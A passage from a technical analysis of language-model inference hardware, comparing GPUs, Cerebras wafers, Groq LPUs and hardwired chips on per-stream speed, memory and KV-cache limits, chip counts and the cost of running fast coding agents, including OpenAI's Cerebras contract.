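tokens per pass = (1 − α^γ) ÷ (1 − α)

With five guesses per round and an acceptance rate of 80 percent, speculative decoding produces about 3.4 tokens per round. If a pass of the small model that makes the guesses takes a tenth as long as a pass of the main model, each round takes 1.5 times as long as an ordinary pass, so output is about 2.2 times as fast. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 70 to 90 percent for pairs of Llama models. He estimates that speculative decoding raises the speed of the 70-billion-parameter Llama from 69 to 95 tokens per second at the same cost, and that of the 405-billion-parameter version from 35 to 71 at 12 percent higher cost.

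The gain shrinks in large batches, where the GPUs have little spare computing capacity for checking guesses. It also depends on the text, since code is easier to predict than conversation. Many newer models have built-in layers that guess their upcoming tokens, a technique called multi-token prediction. vLLM's *MiMo V2.5 Pro* puts the gain at about threefold for a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi.

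Speculative decoding also works on SRAM chips, and Cerebras used it for its record with Kimi K2.6, so the technique alone does not close the gap between GPUs and wafers.

### The fastest GPU systems

The best recent results come from removing delays in software. An ordinary GPU program consists of thousands of small programs, or kernels, that start one after another. Each start takes time, and each kernel writes its results to HBM for the next one to read. TileRT, a program for running language models on Nvidia GPUs, combines the whole model into one kernel that starts once and keeps running. It schedules most of the work in advance, much like Groq's compiler, and fetches data for later steps while earlier ones are running.

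Shan and colleagues tested TileRT with GLM-5.1, a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters from the Chinese company Z.ai, on a server with eight B200 GPUs. TileRT reached 494 tokens per second with 1,000 tokens of input and 340 with 8,000. The best results with conventional software were 256 and 181, using newer GPUs and smaller weights.

TileRT still runs well below the limit set by memory bandwidth. With 8-bit weights, the model reads about 42 gigabytes per token, and the eight GPUs have enough bandwidth to do that about 1,500 times per second. Shan and colleagues attribute the gap to delays, since each generation of GPUs has two to three times the memory bandwidth of the last but takes just as long to respond to a request for data.

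The tested version of TileRT can serve only one stream at a time on its eight GPUs. Even so, its throughput wasn't much worse than that of a conventional system that ran each stream more slowly. With 8,000 tokens of input, TileRT processed 160 tokens per second per GPU in total. A rack of newer GPUs processed 240, but gave each stream 154 tokens per second, less than half of TileRT's speed. A bigger obstacle is that engineers must rework much of the program for each new model design. In August 2026, TileRT supported only a few models, and GLM-5.1 was already a generation old.

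Xiaomi has reported the highest GPU speed for a very large model, more than 1,000 tokens per second with a trillion parameters, 42 billion of them active (*MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed*, June 2026). According to Gizchina's *Xiaomi MiMo V2.5 Pro just hit 1000 tokens per second* (2026), the model ran on a standard server with eight GPUs and peaked at 1,200 tokens per second in demonstrations. The system combines TileRT with 4-bit experts and a form of speculative decoding that predicts a block of tokens at once.

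Most of this speed seems to come from the guesses. The Daily Pac's *Xiaomi MiMo and TileRT Push a 1-Trillion-Parameter Model Past 1000 Tokens* (2026) reports Xiaomi's figure for code, an average of 6.3 accepted tokens per pass. At 1,000 tokens per second, the model makes about 159 passes per second, or one every 6.3 milliseconds. An agent writing less predictable text would generate fewer tokens per second. No outside test had confirmed the speed when Xiaomi announced it.

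These tests also use much shorter inputs than real coding agents do. AgentX, a newer part of InferenceX, replays recorded agent sessions with a median input of 140,000 tokens. Nvidia reports that a GB300 NVL72 rack runs Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, at up to about 215 tokens per second on this test. Kimi K3's reported speed on Cerebras' newest wafers is five to nine times as high, though the workload may not be similar.

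GPUs come closer with smaller models. In 2025, Nvidia reported 1,000 tokens per second per stream for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open model, on B200 GPUs. In February 2026, Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted by Willison, said that Codex-Spark, which runs on Cerebras wafers, exceeded 1,200 tokens per second. Codex-Spark reportedly has the same design as the larger version of gpt-oss.

Wafers therefore have a tenfold advantage mostly over GPU services configured for low cost. Their advantage over GPUs tuned for a single stream is probably closer to two- or threefold for large models with short inputs. The gap may be larger with the long contexts of real agents, but nobody has published a direct comparison.

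### Fewer steps for the same answer

Changes to the model can remove some of the waiting that faster hardware cannot. Erdil points out that Google's PaLM models run attention and the feed-forward step in parallel. This could halve the number of times per layer that GPUs must combine results. A wide model with few layers is also faster than a narrow one with many, even with the same number of parameters.

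Other designs limit how much work a long context adds. In Kimi K3, three of every four layers replace the growing KV cache with a fixed-size summary. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* shows that the work per token in those layers stays the same however long the context is. The remaining quarter use ordinary attention, so the total work per token still grows with the context, but much more slowly.

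Models could also produce fewer tokens. In *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think*, Gwern suggests terser reasoning, larger vocabularies whose tokens cover more text, and programming languages that need fewer tokens for the same program. Gwern guesses that such changes, together with specialized chips, could cut a programming task from 1.5 seconds on Cerebras hardware to about 10 milliseconds. This is speculation about what physics allows, and some of the changes would require training new models.

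### Memory on top of the processor

Stacking DRAM directly on the processor is a compromise between HBM and SRAM. Hybrid bonding can join the two chips face to face, allowing thousands of connections per square millimetre across the whole surface instead of only along the processor's edge.

In LIMINAL, a chip with stacked DRAM has about a quarter of the bandwidth of an SRAM chip but 70 times the memory. Storing DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits per weight would take 19 of these chips, compared with about 1,300 SRAM chips. Davies and colleagues consider DRAM designs the most promising because they can serve large models and long contexts with fewer chips. Stacked DRAM has a smaller advantage over HBM. Nvidia's Rubin already reads 22 terabytes per second from HBM4, compared with 30 for the stacked design, and Rubin has eight times the capacity.

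*LaMoSys3.5D* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) simulates a system that combines several such chips in one package. Some have more arithmetic units, for prefill, and others have more memory, for decode. In tasks with long outputs, the simulated system decoded 17 times as fast as an A100. The A100 dates from 2020, so the advantage over current GPUs would be much smaller.

The main difficulty is that the processor heats the memory above it. DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge that leaks away, and the chip must restore it every 64 milliseconds. Above 85 degrees Celsius, this interval halves with every additional 10 degrees, and the memory can't deliver data while it is restoring charges. In a simulation by Wang and colleagues, a rise from 65 to 105 degrees reduced usable bandwidth by about 10 percent. That loss is tolerable, but heat also makes the chips less reliable and causes them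 to waste more power. Cerebras will face the same problem if it stacks DRAM on its wafers, which already produce about 50 watts per square centimetre.

### A model built into the chip

The HC1 chip from Taalas, a Canadian start-up, doesn't need to load weights because those of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters are built permanently into its circuits. Taalas reports a speed of more than 17,000 tokens per second for a single stream, or about 59 microseconds per token. The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, written by a contractor for Taalas, puts the same model at about 2,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware and 600 on Groq's.

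The chip measures 815 square millimetres, close to the largest size manufacturers can print. It holds the entire model, so it does not need to exchange results with other chips within a layer. The speed is consistent with LIMINAL's conclusion that 10,000 tokens per second requires a smaller model.

Hardwiring makes the chip less flexible because it can run only the model built into it, although customers can adjust the context window and fine-tune the model by adding small sets of extra weights (CNX Software, *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator*, 2026). Meta released that model in July 2024, about a year and a half before Taalas presented the chip in February 2026.

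The Kaitchup reports that the Taalas chip's compression also makes the model's answers clearly worse. The chip stores its weights with a mixture of 3 and 6 bits, and the next generation will use 4 (Willison, 2026, *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*).

At the same density, a trillion-parameter model would need about 125 chips of this size, so communication between chips would again add delay. In a pipeline with one microsecond per hop, the delay would be about 124 microseconds per token, which would still allow several thousand tokens per second. But switching to a newer model would mean replacing all 125 chips, a serious drawback for a laboratory that releases a better model every few months. A small, fixed model has more obvious uses, such as guessing tokens for a larger model in speculative decoding.

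## How many chips one running model needs

Memory capacity determines the smallest number of chips that can run a model. The chips must hold all the weights, including those of experts that a given token doesn't use, and the KV cache of every stream that is running:

number of chips = (weights + streams × cache per stream) ÷ memory per chip

The result is rounded up to a whole chip. For a model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each, the weights alone take up 500 gigabytes:

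| Chip | Memory per chip | Chips for the weights | Racks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | 288 GB | 2 | a small part of one |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | 44 GB | 12 | 6 |
| Groq 3 LPU | 0.5 GB | 1,000 | 4 |
| First Groq chip | 0.23 GB | about 2,200 | 31 |

These counts are minimums. The Groq 3 LPU has no 4-bit format, so a real system would store the weights at 8 bits and need 2,000 LPUs, or eight racks. 3dtested's *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal produces its first chip* lists each LPU's capacity as 512 megabytes instead of 500, which would only lower the 4-bit count from 1,000 to 977.

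Cerebras can use 4-bit weights, as it does for Kimi K2.6, a model of exactly this size. But it keeps each layer on one wafer, so it cannot fill every wafer. If the model has 61 layers of about 8.2 gigabytes each, five layers fit on a wafer, and the minimum goes up from 12 wafers to 13. The actual system has about 20 wafers.

Operators may also use more chips than they need to speed up a stream. Gemma 4 31B, the model in the first outside test of Nvidia's Groq racks, would fit on 62 LPUs at 8 bits per weight. Nvidia ran it on a rack of 256, which divides the work of each layer among more chips and leaves room for long contexts.

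### What 100,000 tokens of context add

The size of the cache depends on the model's design. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to 576 numbers per layer for each token. With 61 layers and 16 bits per number, that comes to about 70 kilobytes per token, or 7 gigabytes for a stream with 100,000 tokens. Adding such streams to the trillion-parameter model gives these minimums:

| Streams | Total memory | Rubin GPUs | WSE-3 wafers | Groq 3 LPUs |
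|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 507 GB | 2 | 12 | 1,014 |
| 20 | 640 GB | 3 | 15 | 1,280 |
| 100 | 1,200 GB | 5 | 28 | 2,400 |
| 256 | 2,292 GB | 8 | 53 | 4,584 |
| 1,000 | 7,500 GB | 27 | 171 | 15,000 |

With more than about 70 streams, the caches take up more memory than the weights. Doubling the context increases cache memory as much as doubling the number of streams.

Attention design can matter as much as the number of streams. If the cache took 164 kilobytes per token, as it does in the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, 256 streams would need 107 wafers instead of 53. At the 1.7 kilobytes per token that Pope estimates for Gemini 3.1, they would need 13, one more than the weights alone require.

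01.me (2024), a blog whose author had worked on a similar SRAM design at Microsoft Research Asia eight years earlier, argued that the approach suited the neural networks of that earlier period but not large language models, because of the KV cache. This objection was strong for the models of 2024 but is weaker for models with a cache a tenth or a hundredth of the size, although agents' longer contexts have used up part of the saving.

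Request length makes a large difference for GPUs too. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* estimates that the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could have generated between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second with a model like Kimi K2.6. The 40-fold range comes from differences in request length.

### How long agents' contexts are

Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 coding-agent requests, which are the best public evidence on context length. The median request had about 96,300 tokens. Many sessions started with more than 100,000 because the agent loads instructions, tool descriptions and other background before it starts work.

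Cerebras plans for an average request of 64,000 tokens. Xie and colleagues think this number is low only because of the 128,000-token limit on Cerebras's public services.

The mean request length is more useful than the median for counting chips, because the total memory needed for caches depends on the total number of tokens. The recorded requests contained about 80 billion tokens, a mean of about 185,000 per request, which is nearly twice the median. A few very long sessions can take up much of the memory. An operator who bought enough memory for the median request would have room for only about half the expected number of streams.

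These requests came from heavy users of coding agents, and other work may need less context. An agent can also shorten its context by replacing its history with a summary, but this may lose details the agent needs later.

The rule counts only the streams running at a given moment. When an agent waits for a test to finish, the system can move its cache to slower memory. According to Xie and colleagues, each CS-3 comes with a separate server that has 6 terabytes of ordinary DRAM for this purpose, enough for about 850 caches of 7 gigabytes. If 20 wafers share a cache equally, each reloads about 350 megabytes, which takes 2.3 milliseconds over its 150-gigabyte-per-second connection. Most tool calls take much longer than that, so a system can support more agents than it has room to run at once, as long as many of them are waiting.

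### The 576-chip Groq system

Groq's early demonstrations are the best-known example of a model spread over hundreds of chips, but sources disagree about which model they ran. Patel and Nishball describe 576 chips running Mixtral. The Next Platform's *Groq Says It Can Deploy 1 Million AI Inference Chips*, based on an interview with Groq's founder Jonathan Ross, describes 576 chips running the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. A Groq engineer quoted in *Real-Time AI with Groq's LPU* also names Llama 2.

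The 576-chip system that Groq itself described ran Llama 2. At the time, Groq's service offered Llama 2 at 300 tokens per second and Mixtral at 480, according to *Groq elevates AI processing speeds with advanced chips*. Groq most likely ran Mixtral on a second system of the same size, where it would also have fit.

The Llama 2 system filled eight racks, each with nine servers of eight chips. Groq normally kept one server per rack as a spare but used all nine for the test. Each prompt had 512 tokens and each answer 1,024. In a demonstration for The Next Platform, the system generated more than 300 tokens per second.

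The 576 chips had about 132 gigabytes of SRAM in total. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 2 would have taken 140 gigabytes, or 609 chips, so it would not have fit uncompressed. The engineer said Groq had converted the weights to 8 bits and kept most of the intermediate results at 16. The weights then took 70 gigabytes, or about 304 chips, which left 62 gigabytes for caches, intermediate results and the program's own instructions.

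With the short prompts in the test, 62 gigabytes could hold the caches of 125 to 250 streams, depending on whether the cache used 16 or 8 bits per number. At 100,000 tokens, a cache of the same design would take at least 16 gigabytes, so there would be room for three. (Llama 2 itself accepts only 4,096 tokens.)

Whether Groq's efficiency claims were plausible also depends on how many streams the system actually ran. Groq said that it used 1 to 3 joules per token, compared with 10 to 30 for Nvidia's H100. Each of the 576 Groq cards could draw up to 275 watts, for a total of 158 kilowatts. At full power, the system would have had to produce more than 50,000 tokens per second to use less than 3 joules per token. That is about 175 streams at 300 tokens per second. With only three streams at that speed, it would have used about 176 joules per token at full power.

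Groq also claimed a tenth of the cost per token. The Next Platform doubted that the hardware cost a tenth as much, since an H100 server sold for more than $400,000 and a tenth of that would be only $69 per Groq chip.

The chips were cheap to manufacture. Patel and Nishball put the price of a Groq wafer at less than $6,000, compared with about $16,000 for Nvidia's, and each H100 also needed about $1,150 of HBM. A wafer has room for roughly 70 chips of Groq's size, so the silicon for the whole system cost around $50,000 if nearly all the chips worked. Most of the system's cost came from everything else, including 144 terabytes of ordinary memory and 144 CPUs, whereas a server with eight H100s needs two CPUs.

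The 576 chips also used far more silicon than two H100s, which have enough memory to run Mixtral in large batches. The 576 chips had a total area of about 418,000 square millimetres, about the same as nine Cerebras wafers, while the two H100s have a total area of about 1,600.

Ross expected newer chips to make such systems much smaller, and The Next Platform guessed that about 100 of Groq's next chips could replace the 576. The Groq 3 LPU has only twice the memory of the first chip, so storing Llama 2's weights alone would still take 140 of them.

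### DeepSeek V4 on wafers and on GPUs

The most detailed comparison for a recent large model is Xie and colleagues' calculation for DeepSeek V4 Pro, whose 1.6 trillion parameters take up 800 gigabytes at 4 bits each. In May 2026, they estimated that a system of 24 CS-3s for this model would cost about as much as five GB300 racks, each with 72 GPUs and 20 terabytes of HBM.

The 24 wafers have 1,056 gigabytes of SRAM, of which about 256 are left for caches after the weights are stored. Each GPU rack can hold the whole model and still have more than 19 terabytes left. For the same money, the GPUs have about 370 times as much room for caches, even though they store five copies of the weights.

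In August, Xie and colleagues estimated that the same model would need at least 20 wafers to run with its full context window of a million tokens, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. Forty wafers would have 960 gigabytes left for caches, or less than 4 gigabytes per request. The estimate therefore relies on DeepSeek V4's compressed cache. With a cache like DeepSeek-V3's, 256 requests of 100,000 tokens would need about 59 wafers.

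The cost comparison depends on the price of a CS-3, and the two articles imply different prices. In May, Xie and colleagues equated one wafer with roughly 16 GPUs, or $1 million of hardware. At that rate, five racks of 72 GPUs cost about as much as 22 or 23 wafers, close to the 24 in their comparison. In August, they put 40 systems at more than $20 million, or more than $500,000 each. At $500,000 each, 24 systems would cost $12 million, which would buy fewer than three GPU racks. Those GPUs would still have about 200 times as much room for caches as the CS-3s.

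The lower price is close to what Xie and colleagues think Cerebras pays to build a CS-3. They first estimated $350,000, including the server that stores idle caches, and raised this to $450,000 when memory prices went up. The wafer accounts for only about $20,000, and the power converters cost nearly as much. Cerebras also pays for the custom masks, the cooling system and 12 reprogrammable chips that connect the wafer to Ethernet. It assembles the system itself instead of paying a contract manufacturer.

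A cheaper wafer would therefore barely lower the price of the system, but simpler power delivery and assembly might. Xie and colleagues expect the newer CS-4 to cost about as much per wafer as the CS-3, because savings from fewer parts should roughly offset the cost of more power and cooling.

### GPT-5.6 Sol

Cerebras has not disclosed how many wafers run GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest OpenAI model known to run on Cerebras hardware. Cerebras (2026) says only that the model runs on multiple CS-3 systems. An outside estimate of 70 to 100 wafers is a guess that neither company has confirmed.

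The guess of 70 to 100 wafers is at least consistent with the published speed of 750 tokens per second, or 1,333 microseconds per token. At 5 microseconds per transfer between wafers, transfers would take 345 to 495 microseconds per token, leaving about 840 to 990 for everything else.

Other systems give a rough idea of the model size the guess implies. Kimi K2.6 runs on about 1.7 times as many wafers as its weights need. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and reportedly runs on 59 wafers, about 1.8 times as many as its weights need if they also use 4 bits. At a similar ratio, 70 to 100 wafers would suit a model with about 3.5 to 5 trillion parameters at 4 bits, or half as many parameters at 8 bits. OpenAI hasn't published the model's size or number format.

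Context length could considerably change the number of chips needed. Xie and colleagues predicted a context limit of 256,000 tokens for the wafer version. Eight days later, Cerebras wrote that the model uses the same precision and context configuration as OpenAI's standard service. If that means the full million tokens, the system needs either a very small cache per token or a lot of spare memory.

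A system of 70 to 100 CS-3s would draw about 1.8 to 2.5 megawatts and cost $32 million to $45 million to build. It would run one model instance, which can serve many agents.

### Why an instance is more than one copy

A pipeline with N stages needs at least N streams to keep every stage busy, so the hardware used per agent depends on how many agents share the pipeline. Kimi K2.6 runs on 20 wafers, and a single agent takes up all of them. If 20 agents share the pipeline, each uses the equivalent of one wafer and can still run at up to 981 tokens per second, for a total of up to about 19,600 tokens per second.

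The minimum number of chips that can hold the weights does not leave enough room for all these streams' caches. Twelve wafers can hold a trillion parameters at 4 bits, with only 28 gigabytes left over. That is enough for the caches of four streams with 100,000 tokens each, so at least eight of the twelve wafers would be idle at any moment.

To keep every wafer busy, N wafers must hold the weights and N caches. Solving for N gives:

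wafers for a full pipeline = weights ÷ (memory per wafer − cache per stream)

With the 7-gigabyte cache, this comes to 14 wafers. At 185,000 tokens, the mean length of the recorded requests, the cache grows to 13 gigabytes and the pipeline needs 17 wafers. At 256,000 tokens, Kimi K2.6's full context window, it needs 20, which is about the number Cerebras uses. The match may be a coincidence, since the wafers also need space for intermediate results and the small model used in speculative decoding.

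The formula also gives a limit on context length. If one stream's cache takes up more than 44 gigabytes, each added wafer provides less memory than its stream needs, so the pipeline can never be full. DeepSeek-V3's cache reaches that size at about 630,000 tokens. Filling the pipeline with million-token agents therefore requires shrinking the cache or moving part of it to other chips.

Groq's LPUs can avoid idle stages by splitting each layer across many chips, but this leaves less capacity for other streams. That is probably why a whole rack running Gemma could serve only about three streams at full speed.

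A GPU system also splits layers over many chips, but it has room for far more streams. Even two Rubin GPUs, the smallest system that can hold the trillion-parameter model, would have 76 gigabytes left after loading the weights, enough for ten streams of 100,000 tokens each.

### Copies per unit of silicon, power and money

The table compares how many agents a 20-wafer system and one GB300 rack can each run at the same context length. Both run the trillion-parameter model with 7 gigabytes of cache per stream.

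| | 20 CS-3 systems | GB300 rack, memory full | GB300 rack at 50 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies with 100,000 tokens each | 54 | 2,785 | about 750 |
| Speed of each copy | up to 981 tokens/s | at most 28 tokens/s | 50 tokens/s |
| Processor silicon per copy | 17,100 mm² | 41 mm² | 150 mm² |
| Power per copy | 9.3 kW | 52 W | 190 W |
| Hardware price per copy | $370,000 | $1,600 | $6,000 |

The calculation assumes each GPU has about 1,600 square millimetres of processor silicon and draws 2 kilowatts, including its share of the rack's power. It uses May prices, at which a million dollars buys one CS-3 or 16 GPUs. The middle column is an extreme case, because the GPUs would have to read all their memory for every token, which takes at least 36 milliseconds. The last column assumes the GPUs achieve half their theoretical memory bandwidth.

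At 50 tokens per second, the GPUs run about 60 times as many copies as the wafers for the same money, about 50 times as many for the same power and about 110 times as many for the same area of processor silicon. But each copy on the wafers could be almost 20 times as fast, so for the same money the GPUs would produce only about three times as many tokens in total.

The wafers' figures are optimistic, because nobody has shown that the system can run 54 streams with 100,000 tokens each at 981 tokens per second. If it can run only one stream per wafer, it supports 20 copies, and the GPUs produce about eight times as many tokens for the same money. But if a CS-3 costs half a million dollars instead of a million, the price difference is half as large.

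Silicon area is the least reliable of the three measures because the table leaves out the memory chips beside each GPU. Xie and colleagues describe eight stacks of HBM per GPU, and each stack has 12 layers of DRAM. If each layer measures roughly 100 square millimetres, a GPU uses about six times as much silicon for memory as for its processor. Including the memory would reduce the GPUs' advantage at 50 tokens per second from about 110-fold to about 16-fold. HBM and advanced processor wafers come from different factories, so the comparison that matters to a chipmaker also depends on which is scarce.

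The comparison changes again if every copy must be fast. In SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens*, four Nvidia GPU systems run DeepSeek V4 Pro at 200 tokens per second per stream when inputs are 8,000 tokens long. With recorded agent sessions, which have much longer contexts, none of the GPU systems with results reaches that speed, though SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* lists results for several of them at 50 tokens per second. Nvidia reports slightly more than 200 tokens per second for Kimi K3, so the limit depends on the model. A buyer who needs 500 tokens per second with a long context cannot get it from these GPU systems at any price.

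The CS-4's wafers have no more memory, so they won't hold more copies, but Xie and colleagues estimate that each wafer draws 42 to 45 kilowatts instead of 25. A megawatt therefore powers about 40 percent fewer wafers and, if memory limits the number of copies, runs about 40 percent fewer copies. Each copy can run up to twice as fast, so a megawatt should still produce slightly more tokens.

Cache is even more expensive to store on LPUs than on a wafer. At Xie and colleagues' round figure of $1 million for 50 LPUs, the 14 chips needed to hold one 7-gigabyte cache cost about $280,000. The same cache takes up about $160,000 of wafer memory or $1,500 of GPU memory.

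This is why Nvidia's design for very large models puts the caches on GPUs and uses the LPUs only for the feed-forward weights. For the trillion-parameter model at 8 bits, eight LPX racks could hold the weights, and one rack of 72 Rubin GPUs could hold more than 2,900 caches of 7 gigabytes each. The LPUs would cost about $40 million, which is $4 million per agent if ten agents share them and $40,000 if 1,000 do, though each agent would run more slowly as the batches grew.

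## Prices, contracts and the number of fast agents existing capacity could run

An agent on a wafer needs many times as much hardware as one on GPUs at ordinary speed. Some buyers pay far more per token for a fast service, which would not be worth running without them.

### What buyers pay for speed

Anthropic's fast mode for Claude Opus 4.6 cost six times as much per token as the standard service and was nominally 2.5 times as fast. Xie and colleagues report that the standard service ran at about 40 tokens per second and that fast mode at first exceeded 100. Data they gathered with OpenRouter, a company that passes requests on to many AI services, showed that by May 2026 fast mode had slowed to about 70 tokens per second, or 1.75 times the standard speed, still at six times the price.

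Xie and colleagues' own firm, SemiAnalysis, was one of those buyers. Its AI spending peaked at an annual rate of $10 million, and 80 percent of its April spending went to fast mode. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 without a fast mode, many of the firm's engineers stayed with the older model. This shows that the demand exists, but SemiAnalysis is one company with an unusual interest in AI, so we can't tell from its habits how common that demand is.

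The price is weak evidence of what the speed costs to produce. Fast mode for Anthropic's newer Fable 5.2 has the same nominal 2.5x speedup but costs only twice the standard price. The extra hardware cost probably didn't fall that much between the two models, so at least one of the prices must depend largely on what customers will pay. Xie and colleagues believe that fast mode for Opus 4.6 was Anthropic's most profitable product.

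GPU benchmarks give a rough idea of the real cost. In one InferenceX setup, raising per-stream speed tenfold cut each GPU's throughput by a factor of 30. If throughput fell at the same rate all along the curve, the cost would follow this rule:

increase in cost per token = (increase in speed)^1.48

A stream 2.5 times as fast would then cost about 3.9 times as much per token, and one 1.75 times as fast would cost about 2.3 times as much. A price six times the standard one is well above both figures. Double the standard price, as for Fable 5.2, is below the 3.9 times figure, but Anthropic could still make money on it if the standard price has a large margin. These numbers are only a guide, because the real curve is flatter at low speeds and steeper near the limit.

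OpenAI gave no price when it announced Ultrafast, which runs GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras wafers. It said it would expand access as capacity grows. Its contract with Cerebras is a better guide to what such a service costs OpenAI.

### OpenAI's contract with Cerebras

In December 2025, OpenAI committed to buying 750 megawatts of inference capacity from Cerebras, which expects to install it in stages from 2026 to 2028. According to Cerebras' quarterly report for the start of 2026, OpenAI can buy another 1.25 gigawatts for installation by the end of 2030, which would bring the total to 2 gigawatts. Cerebras hosts the machines. Xie and colleagues report that OpenAI pays for each stage for three to four years and can extend this to five.

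Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026) cited people familiar with the deal who valued it at more than $10 billion. Cerebras' filings point to a much larger sum. The company had a $24.6 billion backlog of signed but undelivered work at the end of 2025, and Xie and colleagues attribute essentially all of it to OpenAI. The backlog works out to about $33 million per megawatt.

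If each wafer needs 30 kilowatts, OpenAI pays about $980,000 per wafer over three to four years, or $28 to $37 per hour. A wafer that serves one stream at 750 tokens per second generates 2.7 million tokens per hour, so a million tokens would cost OpenAI about $10 to $14. OpenAI charges $40 per million output tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra. The calculation assumes that every wafer is always generating tokens. If the wafers were idle half the time, the cost per token would double.

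An agent with a whole model instance to itself would cost far more, roughly $2,000 to $3,700 per hour on 70 to 100 wafers.

The contract price isn't a precise measure of hardware cost either. OpenAI reimburses Cerebras for data-centre rent and power, and Cerebras counts these payments as revenue, so they may make up part of the $33 million. OpenAI also lent Cerebras $1 billion, which Cerebras can repay in computing capacity, and received the right to buy 33.4 million Cerebras shares for almost nothing. Xie and colleagues value these shares at up to $2.7 billion, roughly a tenth of the revenue they expect from the deal. Claw Times reports that OpenAI gets all the shares only if it buys the full 2 gigawatts.

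### How much capacity is running

In August 2026, Cerebras (2026) reported more than 600 megawatts of data-centre capacity "live and under contract for delivery by the end of 2027". The company did not say how much of this was live, but its revenue allows a rough estimate.

At OpenAI's contract price, one megawatt brings in about $2.1 million to $2.7 million per quarter. Cerebras' cloud business had revenue of $128 million in the second quarter of 2026, not counting reimbursed data-centre costs. At that price, this revenue corresponds to about 47 to 62 megawatts for all its customers. The estimate could be far off, since other customers may pay different rates and some of the revenue comes from other services.

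Cerebras's balance sheet suggests a similar figure. At the end of June, the company owned $987 million of property and equipment. Xie and colleagues estimate that a CS-3 costs $450,000 to build, so if Cerebras owned nothing else, it would have about 2,200 systems, which would draw 66 megawatts at 30 kilowatts each.

Cerebras's adjusted revenue in the third quarter was $231 million, a modest 10 percent more than in the second (Wheatley, 2026, *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*). The backlog rose to $26 billion.

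Cerebras expects to grow much faster in 2027, with revenue more than triple that of 2026. That would be over $2.6 billion, enough for an average of about 240 to 320 megawatts during 2027 at OpenAI's price. Claw Times, citing CNBC, reports that Cerebras expected to earn only 15 percent of its original backlog in 2026 and 2027. Most of OpenAI's 750 megawatts is therefore unlikely to be running before the second half of 2027.

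Nvidia's LPX racks are harder to count, because the start of full production in August does not show how many exist. A thousand racks would have 128 terabytes of SRAM, as much as 2,900 wafers. That much memory could hold about 125 instances of a trillion-parameter model with 8-bit weights, or 25 instances of a model five times as large. The number of agents would depend mostly on the GPUs that hold the KV caches.

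### From megawatts to fast agents

The number of fast streams that 750 megawatts could support depends on three assumptions:

1. Each wafer needs 30 kilowatts. The wafer itself draws 25, and the other 5 are an allowance for losses in power conversion, pumps, network chips and the server that stores idle caches. This gives 25,000 wafers.
2. A frontier model such as GPT-5.6 Sol takes up 70 to 100 wafers, as in the unconfirmed outside estimate. This gives 250 to 357 model instances.
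3. Each wafer is one stage of a pipeline and works on one stream at a time. This gives 25,000 streams.

The table varies the last two assumptions.

| Wafers per instance | Instances | Streams if each instance serves one agent | Streams at one per wafer | Streams at two per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (Kimi K2.6) | 1,250 | 1,250 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| 70 | 357 | 357 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| 100 | 250 | 250 | 25,000 | 50,000 |
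| 200 | 125 | 125 | 25,000 | 50,000 |

The size of GPT-5.6 Sol is uncertain, but it does not affect the number of streams as long as the pipelines are full. A larger model needs more wafers per instance, but each instance then serves more streams. However, model size matters a great deal to a laboratory that wants to run one agent per instance.

Memory probably limits each wafer to one or two streams. Kimi K2.6 and Kimi K3 run on about 1.75 times as many wafers as their weights need, which leaves roughly 19 gigabytes per wafer for other data. With a cache like DeepSeek-V3's, two streams of 100,000 tokens take 14 gigabytes. At 185,000 tokens, the mean for recorded coding requests, only one stream fits.

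The power needed per wafer is uncertain. A CS-3 has twelve 3.3-kilowatt power supplies, or about 40 kilowatts in total. If an operator had to reserve all of that, 750 megawatts would power only 18,750 wafers. The newer CS-4 draws 42 to 45 kilowatts per wafer, which lowers the count to about 17,000, though each stream could be up to twice as fast. Cerebras planned to start shipping the CS-4 in 2026, so much of OpenAI's capacity may consist of these machines.

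Reading prompts could reduce the number of streams much further. Cerebras expects throughput to rise up to fivefold when AMD's GPUs handle this step, called prefill. If all of that gain comes from freeing the wafers' time, wafers working alone spend up to four fifths of their time on prompts. At that upper limit, the 25,000 wafers could keep only about 5,000 streams writing continuously. Adding GPUs avoids this, but if their power counts towards the 750 megawatts, there will be fewer wafers.

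Applying the basic assumptions to the other amounts of capacity gives the following results:

| Capacity | Power | Wafers, or streams at one per wafer | Instances of 70 to 100 wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in mid-2026, estimated from revenue | 47–62 MW | 1,600–2,100 | 16–30 |
| Live or under contract for the end of 2027 | 600 MW | 20,000 | 200–286 |
| OpenAI's commitment through 2028 | 750 MW | 25,000 | 250–357 |
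| OpenAI's commitment and full option | 2,000 MW | 66,700 | 667–952 |

The first two rows cover all of Cerebras' customers, so they overlap with OpenAI's commitment. They also assume that every wafer runs a frontier model, but some run smaller ones such as Codex-Spark. In mid-2026, all Cerebras cloud capacity could run perhaps 2,000 fast agents on a model like GPT-5.6 Sol, and fewer if the wafers also had to process the prompts. The number of agents at work could be somewhat higher, since an agent waiting for a tool doesn't need a stream.

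### The same power in GPUs

A GB300 rack draws about 144 kilowatts, so 750 megawatts would power about 5,200 racks. By the earlier estimate, each rack could run 750 copies of a trillion-parameter model at 50 tokens per second, with 100,000 tokens of context per copy. Together, the racks could run about 3.9 million copies.

GPT-5.6 Sol may be larger. If it has five trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each, its weights would take 2.5 terabytes, and the GPUs would have to read nearly all of them in every pass. At half their theoretical bandwidth, the GPUs can read about 5.8 terabytes in the 20 milliseconds available for each token. That leaves 3.3 terabytes for reading the caches, one for each copy of the model, which is enough for about 470 copies per rack, or 2.4 million in total.

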